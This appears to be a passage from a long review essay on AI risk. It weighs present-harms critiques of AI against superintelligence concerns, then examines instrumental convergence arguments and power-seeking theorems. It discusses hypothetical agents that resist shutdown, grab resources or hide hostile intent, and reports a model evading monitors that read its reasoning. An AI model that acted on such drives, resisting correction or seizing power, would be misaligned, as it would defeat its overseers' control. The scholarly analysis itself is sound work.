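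The paper's two main graphs give this conclusion little support. One shows AI progress as a smooth line with no sudden acceleration, but El Louadi calculated the line from the growth of computing power and a known formula that relates computing power to a model's errors. It would have been smooth however the models had actually performed. The other shows yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, falling from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rose sharply. By 2025 the best models were close to full marks, so they had few points left to gain.

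Events in 2026 weakened the claim further. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, reported in November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record and beaten the earlier trend. That month, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported that the model showed more signs of detecting when researchers were testing it and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. These findings are evidence of limited strategic awareness, but they do not show a system improving itself without human help, and El Louadi's claim has held up better there. But it is unreasonable to demand an observed case of lethal, uncorrectable misalignment, because such a case would already be the disaster.

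Narayanan and Kapoor have adjusted their position as the evidence has changed. In a July 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that their framework holds unless there is a break with the past, perhaps because AI begins to improve itself, and that people should take this possibility seriously. Some of their predictions also look doubtful. Their 2025 essay predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, argues that both predictions are failing. The charity experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which AI outdid professional canvassers, counts against the second prediction, although donors may not think they acted against their interests.

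The essay's argument about speed does not depend on those predictions, because a model can become much more capable while hospitals and courts keep working as before. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

### People who are being hurt now

Someone who takes the risk of extinction seriously might still think that Brian Russell's claim comes first. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) defend a view of this kind in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decisions. They say that they take long-term risks seriously and that future people matter, but they object to setting priorities by multiplying an outcome's probability by the number of people it affects. If that number includes countless future generations,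 even a 1% chance of extinction outweighs any injustice happening today.

Loi and colleagues think this arithmetic leaves out rights. In their view, gains elsewhere cannot simply cancel a violation of someone's basic rights, such as a wrongful arrest. They also distrust the probabilities, which come from expert opinion rather than from counting how often something has happened. They suspect that the method favours simple causal stories, though they admit that this needs empirical research. In a more complex story, rights violations weaken democracy until governments can no longer cooperate against serious threats. They consider this about as plausible a route to the collapse of civilisation as misaligned AI.

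The people harmed are often those least able to fight back. Raji and colleagues cite facial-recognition tools that fail on darker-skinned women, and a hospital algorithm whose errors mostly affect Black and poorer patients. O'Sullivan adds that hundreds of thousands of people, mainly in poorer countries, are paid little to train content filters by looking at images of child abuse and sexual violence.

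Much of AlgorithmWatch's case is weaker if the danger is close. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within ten years at more than 10%. With about eight billion people alive, a 10% chance means an expected 800 million deaths, not counting future generations. If Hubinger's figure is a hundred times too high, the expected toll is still eight million. Appealing to rights doesn't settle which harms to put first either, since killing everyone would violate everyone's rights, including those of the poor.

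AlgorithmWatch can still reply that Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement. The argument from rights also supports a more modest position than putting present harms first, namely that a society should not let an estimate about the future lead it to abandon people it is already wronging. That position requires a minimum of attention to present victims but leaves open how to divide the remaining attention.

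### Remedies that already exist

Raji and colleagues start with present harms for the more practical reason that the law can already deal with many of them. They reviewed 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which an AI product failed and people reported harm. Some products were meant to do the impossible, such as detect criminality from a face. Others had design errors, broke down in real use, or did not do what their sellers claimed.

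Amazon's facial-recognition product, Rekognition, shows how the approach works. When the American Civil Liberties Union used it to compare members of Congress with a database of mugshots, the software produced 28 false matches. Amazon replied that police should accept only matches with at least 95% or 99% confidence, but its promotional material had used 80% or 85%. A regulator can act on that discrepancy without a theory of fairness. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can pursue misleading claims about a product without proving that the company meant to deceive. Buyers can rely on warranties, and a discrimination case is easier to make if the software doesn't predict what it is supposed to predict.

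These remedies are weaker in practice. Raji and colleagues note that no court had yet held a company liable for defective software under product liability law, partly because judges were unsure whether software counts as a product. Narayanan and Kapoor compare self-driving cars with social media. The car company Cruise lost its licence and fell behind a more careful competitor, because a crash is easy to trace to the car. Regulators have done much less about social media feeds, whose effects researchers still dispute. Many AI harms are more like those of social media than like car crashes.

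Raji and colleagues also thought that people who feared losing control of AI overestimated how well it worked. In 2022, they called the fear "extremely premature" because a system has to work before it can become too capable. That objection is much less convincing now for the most advanced models. In *AI #195*, a weekly newsletter, Zvi (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.2 as a tool for the hardest and most complex tasks, and thinks superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year.

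But better models do not fix the older software that decides who gets a loan or a flat. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as assessing the risk that someone will commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Newer methods also make errors. A tool made by the company Epic to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, was trained partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for it. The tool looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

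Superintelligence-risk researchers can accept all this and still point out that courts and regulators mostly learn from failure. Airlines became safer because investigators could study each crash while other planes kept flying. An AI agent that people could not switch off might leave nobody able to investigate. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether smaller failures will come first and give warning, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Even if a harm can be remedied, that doesn't show who should work on it. Victims of bad tenant screening, for example, may need lawyers and inspectors more than they need another AI researcher.

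### Who is responsible?

O'Sullivan objects to talk of superintelligence mainly on political grounds. Executives such as OpenAI's Sam Altman warn of a dangerous machine while racing to build it, and so present themselves as the only people fit to guard against it. Such talk also turns questions about what companies do to their workers into puzzles about consciousness and control. O'Sullivan wants workers to have a say over the software that manages them, and wants citizens' assemblies with real authority over uses such as facial recognition in their cities.

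Gebru and Torres (2024) trace the ambition to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do almost any intellectual task, to a group of movements they call TESCREAL. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Most of these movements hope to use technology to surpass present human limits. DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, summarizes the paper in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. According to that summary, Gebru and Torres argue that the movements' values go back to twentieth-century eugenics, that discriminatory attitudes from that tradition survive in the effort to build AGI, and that companies use the language of safety to avoid being held to account.

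Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on this history. To test a system, engineers need to know what it should do and under what conditions, which they know for a system built for a defined task but not for one meant to do everything. Gebru and Torres therefore urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks and to develop safety procedures for each.

Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* asks whether the TESCREAL label explains anything. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) warns that sceptics of AGI, Gebru and Torres among them, risk treating its supporters as more alike than they are. Effective altruists who want to slow AI down and investors who want to speed it up don't fit well into one ideology. Even if Gebru and Torres are right about where these ideas came from, that history doesn't show whether a very capable agent would resist shutdown.

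Their engineering argument, that nobody can test a general system for safety, is harder to dismiss. Superintelligence-risk researchers have little reason to reject it, because if it is true, it is a reason not to build such a system, and many of them already argue against building one.

Researchers can also hold companies responsible while studying how their products might escape control. After an explosion at a chemical plant, investigators ask both what the owners neglected and what happened in the tank. O'Sullivan concedes that abstract work on superintelligence has clarified questions about control and long-term risk. The remaining complaint is that such work draws attention and lawmaking away from present harms. That claim requires evidence about budgets and legislation.

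### Who gains from the warnings?

The charge of self-interest is easy to make because warnings about AI's power also make the product seem impressive. The columnist Yglesias notes in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (2026) that people who fear AI and people who celebrate it agree that it will be immensely powerful. The investment advice Yglesias got from those who fear it was mostly optimistic, such as to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* treats talk of AGI as marketing, and cites an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that defined AGI as AI able to generate $100 billion in profits.

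Loi and colleagues add that extinction is a convenient risk for a company to worry about, because the company's profits are safe if its AI stays under control and no longer matter if everyone dies. A company can therefore fund research on superintelligence and look responsible without changing anything it sells.

Events in autumn 2026 tested the charge. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, a former employer, of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger publicly supported Coxon with the estimate of more than 10%. On 9 September Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that the figure was "not unreasonable". Within days Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Elon Musk backed calls to slow AI development.

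Lennard (2026), writing from the left in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, found the timing of the CEOs' warnings suspicious because public opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), blamed the industry for setting the terms of the debate, and journalists for assuming that the people who build AI know best. Messer, an optimist, argued in *Fortune* that everyone who promotes the story of humanity's end has something to sell (*The death of humanity*, 2026). On the right, President Trump's adviser David Sacks called Amodei's November proposal for legislation "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026).

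Lennard and Sacks accuse the companies of nearly opposite schemes. Lennard thinks the warnings help the companies avoid dealing with harms they already cause, while Sacks thinks the companies want rules they can shape to suit themselves. Both could be right if companies want rules for future models that are too strict for most competitors to meet, and loose rules for the products they sell now. But Amodei's proposal would also let the government block risky training, at Anthropic as well as its competitors. Loi and colleagues' argument that worrying about extinction costs nothing applies to talk and research, but much less to a slowdown, which would delay the products that investors are paying for.

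The market evidence is mixed on whether the warnings were a campaign to excite investors. Lennard acknowledges that AI shares fell during the warnings, which is not what such a campaign should produce. But Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November, so its leaders had strong reasons to care what investors thought of its technology.

Self-interest explains even less about people who have no company to promote. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers, and Coxon gave up a job. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think nobody should build superintelligence. Good and Bostrom described the danger before any of today's chatbots existed, so companies didn't invent the idea, though they may have exploited it. Ball suggests that the industry's leaders have come to believe their own myth, which would make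 them mistaken rather than dishonest.

Those who play down the danger have interests too. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, one of the four authors who called existential risk an illusion, is a vice president at Google. His job doesn't make their argument about mines and chip factories wrong, and the same standard should apply to Amodei. A motive is a good reason to check a company's claims independently and to keep it from writing its own rules, but it can't show that the claims are false. In *The men building AI want us to fear it. We should*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) similarly argue that the executives may be acting for selfish reasons, but that ignoring the danger could be catastrophic.

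### Where the critics disagree

These researchers disagree about what is wrong with today's AI. Raji and colleagues worry about products that fail. The warehouse devices O'Sullivan describes do what Amazon's managers want, so a law against defective products would not help the workers who carry them. Those workers need labour law or a union contract, and O'Sullivan reports that some unions have already negotiated clauses on software that manages staff.

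Raji and colleagues also criticise other critics of technology for "criti-hype", the historian Lee Vinsel's word for criticism that exaggerates a technology's power to condemn it. They give the example of disinformation researchers who accept companies' claims that their algorithms can control how people vote. O'Sullivan's statement that generative AI has made it impossible to tell truth from fabrication is open to the same objection, because it goes well beyond the evidence on deepfakes.

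Researchers who put present harms first also disagree about superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor think the concept is incoherent as people usually describe it. Richards and colleagues think extinction by a superintelligent AI is possible but unlikely, and support some research on it. Gebru and Torres want researchers to stop trying to build AGI, while Narayanan and Kapoor fear that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

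Narayanan and Kapoor don't fit neatly among present-harms researchers. They think that inequality, job losses and the erosion of trust matter more than rogue machines, but in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) they announced that they would write less about AI's present effects and more about its medium-term future. In November 2026 they and Rishi Bommasani founded a research organisation to study, among other things, the prospects of self-improving AI. Its founding statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), includes alignment among the defences society needs, but calls resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from failures, the most neglected of them.

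## How does instrumental convergence lead from an ordinary goal to a threat?

Superintelligence-risk researchers usually cite instrumental convergence to explain why an AI agent whose job is to cut a shipping company's costs would work against the company's managers, or even against everyone else. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of very different goals to call for the same means. The best-known early version of the argument, from 2008, was about a chess robot. Since then, one group of researchers has turned part of the argument into a theorem, and several philosophers have asked how much the theorem proves.

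### A chess robot that resists being unplugged

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain tendencies, which he called drives, "unless explicitly counteracted". He presented these drives at a conference in March 2008, using a chess-playing robot as his example, and published the talk as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009).

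Omohundro assumed only that the robot has a goal and takes whatever actions are most likely to achieve it. Like the shipping agent, the robot would resist being switched off, because it could then play no more chess. More computing power and energy would help it play, and its goal gives it no reason not to take them from other people. The robot would also resist changes to its goal, because a future version that preferred checkers would play less chess. Omohundro compared such a robot to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

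He doubted that simple prohibitions would help. If programmers gave a system an aversion to changing its own code, for example, it could write a second program to do the work the first one avoided. He hoped instead that designers could build human values into such systems from the start.

Omohundro also expected these systems to become more consistent over time. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis can travel in circles for ever, spending money without ending up better off. A system able to rewrite itself would have reason to remove such flaws before anyone exploited them, until it behaved like the rational agent of economic theory, which gives every outcome a numerical score and chooses the action with the highest expected score. Nick Bostrom was less sure. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) points out that an agent that never expects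 to meet a clever bookmaker loses little by holding some inconsistent beliefs, and saves the effort of sorting them out.

*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, a 2018 post on a Utrecht University blog called Responsible Intelligent Systems, objects that a chess program's goals have no meaning outside the program's search space. Such a program compares sequences of moves on a board. Stopping an engineer from unplugging it isn't one of those moves, so the program can't choose it. The objection is right about chess programs, but it doesn't apply to a system that models the engineer and the plug and can act on both.

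Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) argues that a system whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because "being turned off means that you play no chess". Omohundro complained that clever people still rejected this argument, though his nine-year-old nephew could follow it. The logic is simple, but it applies only to a system that knows it can be turned off and can act to prevent it.

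### Bostrom's two theses

Bostrom stated the argument as a pair of theses, the form most later writers use. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. That skill can serve any goal, so a highly intelligent agent might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or to calculate the digits of pi.

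Bostrom holds that even a very intelligent agent may not discover what is morally right and act on it. He argues that even if moral facts exist and fully grasping them would move anyone to act, an agent could be excellent at planning and still lack whatever it takes to grasp them. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower claim, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe.

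Both versions are about which combinations of goal and intelligence are possible. They give no reason to think that developers will build a sand-counter, and Bostrom adds that a possible combination may still be hard to produce. The thesis is therefore a good reason not to assume that intelligence alone will give future AI good goals, but it is weak evidence that those goals will be bad.

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that some instrumental goals raise an agent's chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five such goals, with exceptions that people who cite him often leave out.

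| Instrumental goal | Why it usually helps | When it may not |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in existence | An agent that is still around can keep working towards its goal | Software that can copy itself may not need any particular copy |
| Keeping the same final goals | A future self with other goals would work for those instead | Changing a goal visibly may win the trust of a partner in a deal |
| Becoming more intelligent | Better reasoning leads to better decisions | Reliable expert advice may be cheaper |
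| Better technology | The same inputs produce more | Development may cost more than it returns |
| More resources | Almost every project needs matter and energy | Rivals may already hold them, or they may cost too much to get |

Even an agent with a modest goal could keep seeking resources. Suppose it wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to check and recheck the count. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but Bostrom argues that the agent would continue as long as checking had no relevant downside and no other action served its goal better.

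Good behaviour is not a reliable safeguard either. An agent that wants only digits of pi might cooperate with people for years because cooperation gets it more digits. If destroying humanity would later get it even more, its behaviour would change at once, even though its goal had stayed the same. Such an agent would behave well in the minor roles where Narayanan and Kapoor expect bad behaviour to show.

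### Six premises from capable agents to catastrophe

Bostrom's theses don't by themselves imply a disaster. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, supplied the missing steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considered AI agents that make plans, outperform the best humans at tasks such as research, strategy or persuasion, and have what he calls strategic awareness, meaning they can predict with reasonable accuracy what would follow from gaining power over people. A chess program that knows only its board lacks this awareness.

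Carlsmith's argument has six premises about the period up to 2070, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Role of instrumental convergence |
|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such agents | None |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | None |
| 3. Agents that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than agents that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | Central: it links flawed goals in general to power-seeking |
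| 4. Some deployed agents seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say more than $1 trillion | Central: it gives them the motive |
| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | Partial: agents that seek power also have reason to resist correction |
| 6. This loss is an existential catastrophe | None |

In April 2021 Carlsmith put the chance that all six premises would come true at about 5%, and by May 2022 he put it at more than 10%. He called the first estimate highly unstable, and both are personal judgements. A chain of premises can look more certain than it is. If each of six premises has an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before, the chance that all six are true is only about 26%. But a risk of this size is worth worrying about even if every premise is open to doubt.

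Carlsmith explains premises 3 and 4 with an AI that manages an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, but a flaw in its goals makes it supply only town A during certain storms. This could seriously harm people in town B, but it doesn't threaten humanity. The system would be much more dangerous if it hacked into other computers to plan town A's supply better, or stopped the engineers from removing it. A nuclear accident can spread contamination over a large area, but an AI like this could also plan against the people trying to contain it.

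Carlsmith uses "instrumental convergence" to mean the claim that if a strategically aware agent makes plans in pursuit of a flawed goal, we should by default expect it to also seek power in some circumstances. If flawed goals didn't lead to power-seeking, they would still cause failures like the blackout in town B, some of them terrible, but courts and regulators could deal with these one at a time.

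Carlsmith treats the claim as empirical, so it could turn out to be false. Developers will presumably penalise any grab for power they notice, and this training might produce agents that never consider such plans, even if their goals have other flaws. He thinks this would be "a delicate dance", because the agent would have to know that power would help it and still consistently leave power out of its plans.

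Carlsmith also considers the objection, raised by Steven Pinker and others, that plenty of intelligent people have no wish to conquer anyone. He agrees that power-seeking depends on the combination of an agent's abilities, goals and circumstances, not just on planning. But most people couldn't take over the world if they tried, so their restraint is weak evidence about how an agent with that ability would behave.

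Carlsmith's best example from a real system is a game of hide-and-seek. OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents, rewarding one for staying hidden and the other for finding it. Neither team was rewarded for touching the blocks and ramps around them, but both learned to take control of them, and the hiders locked ramps away before the seekers could use them. This is a simple form of resource acquisition. However, the agents' small world contained little else to acquire, and Carlsmith suspects the designers wanted to see whether agents would learn to use tools.

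### A theorem about most goals

When an argument relies on examples, readers may suspect that someone picked them to fit. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) therefore tried to prove something about goals in general.

Suppose a robot stands at a fork. If it goes left, it shuts down for good. If it goes right, it enters a room with three doors, each leading to a different permanent outcome. We know nothing about the robot's goal except that it cares only about where it ends up, so we give each of the four outcomes, including shutdown, an independent random value between 0 and 1.

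Each of the four outcomes is equally likely to have the highest value, and three of them are on the right. A robot that always heads for the best outcome therefore goes right three times out of four. With 99 doors, it would go right 99 times out of 100. The robot usually avoids shutdown because shutdown is only one of several possible outcomes, not because it fears death.

To get a result that doesn't depend on drawing goals at random, Turner and colleagues start with any reward function, a rule that gives a number to each state the agent can be in, and shuffle those numbers among the states. If the numbers for the robot's four outcomes are 4, 3, 2 and 1, there are 24 ways to assign them. Shutdown gets the highest number in 6 of these, and an outcome behind a door gets it in the other 18.

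In the paper, "most reward functions" favour going right if, whichever reward function we start with, at least as many of its shuffled versions favour going right as favour going left. This test applies even to a reward function that someone wrote to make the robot shut down. If shutdown is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0, shuffling can put the 1 in four places, and in three of them the robot goes right. The test counts every shuffled version equally, although Turner and colleagues note that some may be much more likely than others in practice.

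They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. An agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. A number γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count, so that a reward one step away is worth γ times its face value, and one two steps away γ² times. If V(s, γ) is the highest total an agent can get starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s, then:

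POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average of [V(s, γ) − R(s)]

The average is over the reward functions the agent might have. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. At the fork, the shutdown state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one random number between 0 and 1. The room has a POWER of 3/4, the average of the highest of three such numbers. The robot's chance of going right is also 3/4, because the chance that another random number falls below the highest of the three equals that highest number's average.

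One of their theorems holds however much the agent cares about the future, but it requires the possibilities after one action to include a copy of those after the other, which is rare in real environments. Another applies to very patient agents, which care about average reward in the long run, and considers only the places where an agent can end up. It covers both the fork and the video game Pac-Man. When a ghost is about to catch the player, staying alive leaves thousands of possible futures open, while dying leaves one. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including many that have nothing to do with the game's score.

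Even in this theory, acting optimally doesn't always mean seeking power. Turner and colleagues describe a choice between a place that gives access to three final outcomes and one that gives access to only two of them. The first place has more POWER (3/4 against 2/3), but it is a detour on the way to the two outcomes they share. Going there is optimal only if the agent's goal is the remaining outcome, which happens a third of the time.

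Turner and colleagues write that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI would seek power, and they only conjecture that their agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. These agents always act optimally, which trained systems rarely do, and can see everything relevant about their situation. Designers also try to choose good reward functions, so nobody should treat an AI's goal as random. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli studied a broader class of decision-makers in 2022, and Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár studied trained agents in 2023.

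### Useful, pursued, and pursued to the point of catastrophe

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the debate conflates several claims. He separates two in Bostrom's definition. The first is that certain things would help with a wide range of goals, and the second is that a wide range of agents would therefore pursue them. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* draws a similar distinction, which it takes from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow. Thorstad adds a third claim, that agents would pursue these things so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The argument for existential risk needs this third claim, but Thorstad thinks its defenders have mostly argued for the first.

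An agent with several goals will often give up something useful to protect something else it values. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people want some money, but few will rob a bank for it, and very few want to rule the world.

Carlsmith would answer that a misaligned AI might lack these other values. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that cared slightly too much about whether people drink green tea would be misaligned but almost harmless. A catastrophe requires an AI that cares far too little about avoiding the disempowerment of humanity, or that wants something else so much that it would disempower humanity anyway.

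The usual evidence for misalignment falls well short of that. One simulated agent, which lost reward for every dry tomato plant it could see, put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, and when researchers put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad points out that these are very simple systems, while language models are trained on enough text to be able to explain why nobody would want such behaviour.

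Thorstad tests the point on a thought experiment by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligent system told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone tumours because this is the fastest way to run drug trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, what it would do if told the same thing. It listed sensible research strategies, and when he suggested giving everyone tumours, it refused and explained why that would be wrong.

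This exchange counts against stories in which a machine ruins the world by taking an instruction too literally, but it is much weaker evidence about what an AI wants. Under the orthogonality thesis, an agent could understand morality perfectly and still pursue something else, and it would have good reason to give the same answer as GPT-4o. Thorstad himself says that a system that intended to disempower people would be unlikely to announce it. Researchers now get better evidence by testing what models do when they have the means and a motive.

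The bank example doesn't refute instrumental convergence, because the money would still be useful to Thorstad, even though his other values outweigh that usefulness. The dispute then becomes whether training will reliably give AI systems values strong enough to do the same.

### Dreamland

Thorstad has three objections to the theorem. The first is that it is about the wrong thing, because an agent with more POWER is better placed to achieve its goals, whatever they are, and they might include saving the whales. Avoiding shutdown also doesn't obviously require control of the world, since an agent might only need to leave a copy of itself on another server. It would need more if people were determined to track down every copy, but the theorem includes no argument about what people would do.

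His second objection is a thought experiment that replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep. The agent can move freely around Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland has ten states and the agent can settle in any of them, the robot at the fork has thirteen possible outcomes, ten on the left and three on the right. If their values are independent, the best one lies in Dreamland with probability 10/13, or about 77%. By the same reasoning that predicted resistance to shutdown, most agents would enter Dreamland and stay there, harmlessly.

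Thorstad thinks defenders of the theorem have two possible replies, and that both weaken their case. If they accept the prediction, they must also accept that developers have an easy way to make AI safe. If they say an intelligent agent would see that ten ways of counting sheep are much alike, and would value them alike, they can no longer infer how attractive an option is from the number of states it leads to. The argument that agents avoid shutdown depended on that inference.

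The second reply is better, and it suggests a partial repair. If the ten sheep-counting states always have the same value, they amount to a single random draw, and the odds return to 3/4 in favour of the room. Counting works if we count only the differences that the agent cares about. But to identify those differences, we need to know something about the agent's goals, which the theorem was supposed to make unnecessary.

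Dreamland doesn't undermine Omohundro's original argument, which doesn't rely on counting. When we know an agent's goal, we can ask directly whether staying on would help achieve it. The shipping agent can't reduce costs while it is in Dreamland, so going there is as bad for its goal as being shut down.

The third objection is that the way a system acquires its goals may make some goals much more likely than others. Thorstad imagines a choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. If the two values were swapped, he would rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way. If blackmail and murder are added to his options, three quarters of the ways to shuffle the four values favour a crime, the same fraction as for the robot at the fork, but Thorstad is no more dangerous than before.

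An AI system likewise gets its goals from a particular training process. Thorstad thinks a superintelligent agent with imperfect training and an imperfect grasp of morality could still reliably conclude that it is better to shut down than to disempower humanity.

This is his strongest objection, and Turner and colleagues anticipated part of it by noting that designers don't pick reward functions at random. They also warned that designers may find it hard to specify a reward function that doesn't encourage dangerous power-seeking. The objection shows that a count of possible goals is poor evidence of danger, but not that training is safe. Training can make bad goals more likely as well as good ones, particularly if it rewards results and the people running it can't see how the system achieved them.

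### When does power predict what an agent will do?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that rationality alone would bias an agent with random desires towards choices that leave less to chance and, as Bostrom had suggested, towards keeping its present desires. According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds some tendency to keep options open, but argues that disempowering humans might close options by leaving fewer agents to deal with. These results are weaker than Bostrom's thesis, because a bias only makes some choices more likely than others, and the biases Gallow finds don't clearly favour seizing power.

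Even the bias towards keeping one's goals is in dispute. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises the more basic difficulty that the argument for instrumental convergence needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

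Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) offers a partial defence, in reply to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. Tarsney models agents that make a series of choices, with chance events in between, until they reach a final outcome. He assumes very little about their goals: no outcome is favoured in advance, any set of preferences is possible, and the agent isn't indifferent between all the outcomes.

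Tarsney considers an agent more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for the possible outcomes. In the simplest case, an agent in position A can do everything it could do in position B, and more. An agent whose goals are chosen at random is more likely to choose A than B. If A widens the range in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is practically certain to choose A and will even accept a small risk to reach it.

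Survival roughly fits this pattern. A living agent can do nothing, which affects the world much as being dead would, and it can also act. Gallow had warned that some definitions of power make its usefulness true by definition and therefore uninteresting. Tarsney accepts that his first results are elementary, but they show that an agent may give something up or take a risk for the sake of power.

However, these results don't cover choices that involve trade-offs, as real choices usually do. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what agents with random goals will do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. A second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6. Which option is better for the agent depends on how many of the outcomes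 would satisfy it.

| Agent's values | Expected value of ruling one out | Expected value of boosting one |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The first agent wants protection against the one bad outcome, and the second wants a better chance of the one good outcome. We can't say which option an agent will see as the more useful kind of power unless we know which of the two it is.

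The difficulty disappears when the power is absolute or close to it. Both agents would greatly value being able to bring about any outcome for certain, and would value nearly as much being able to bring about almost any outcome almost for certain. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of getting near-absolute power. It may predict little about agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people face rivals, and where seeking power is risky and rules out pleasant alternatives such as a quiet private life.

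The argument's strength therefore depends partly on how far ahead an AI could get. Someone who expects a single system to surpass every rival and government has good reason to think it would seek power. Narayanan and Kapoor have much less reason to think so, because they expect people to stay in control.

An agent can also gain power in Tarsney's sense without taking it from anyone. He imagines friends ordering a pizza. They are all so obliging that any of them could decide the toppings by speaking up, so each has complete power over the pizza and nobody has lost any. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way. The off switch is a clear case, because an agent can't guarantee that it will stay on while people can still turn it off.

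Tarsney writes that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power "would be more than enough to worry about". This is fair, but he has not shown that the chance is anywhere near 50%. His results concern agents whose goals we know nothing about, and he says he has given no reason to think real AI systems will be like that.

### The version that survives

The strongest version of instrumental convergence, that nearly any goal would lead a superintelligent agent to disempower humanity, doesn't hold up against these objections. No one has proved it, and counting possible goals can't establish it, because the count depends on how one divides the outcomes and doesn't account for how training selects goals.

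A conditional version of the argument still holds. If an agent makes plans about the real world, knows that people can stop it, and has a goal that takes time to achieve, it usually has some reason to keep running and gain resources. Whether it acts on that reason depends on what else it values and the downsides of trying. This is close to what Omohundro said in 2008, since he allowed that designers could counteract such drives. He underestimated the possibility that ordinary training would do much of this.

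Carlsmith's third and fourth premises require that flawed goals in very capable agents often lead to dangerous power-seeking, and that developers can't easily train it out. Neither Turner's mathematics nor Thorstad's criticism settles whether this is true. An agent has more reason to seek power when it is more likely to succeed, so the values that restrain it must be more robust in more capable systems, which developers have the least experience with.

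## Do today's AI systems behave as instrumental convergence predicts?

Instrumental convergence is a theory about why agents avoid shutdown or acquire resources, so a model doing either is not enough to support it. The behaviour must also help the agent with its task, appear without anyone asking for it or hinting at it, and recur in agents with quite different goals.

Other causes can produce the same behaviour. A model may misunderstand its situation, or treat a test as a story and play the part of a rogue machine. If its instructions conflict, it may obey the one the researchers expected it to ignore. Researchers can rule out some of these causes by changing one feature of a test at a time. For example, if a model keeps taking a forbidden shortcut when the shortcut no longer helps, the shortcut's usefulness does not explain the behaviour.

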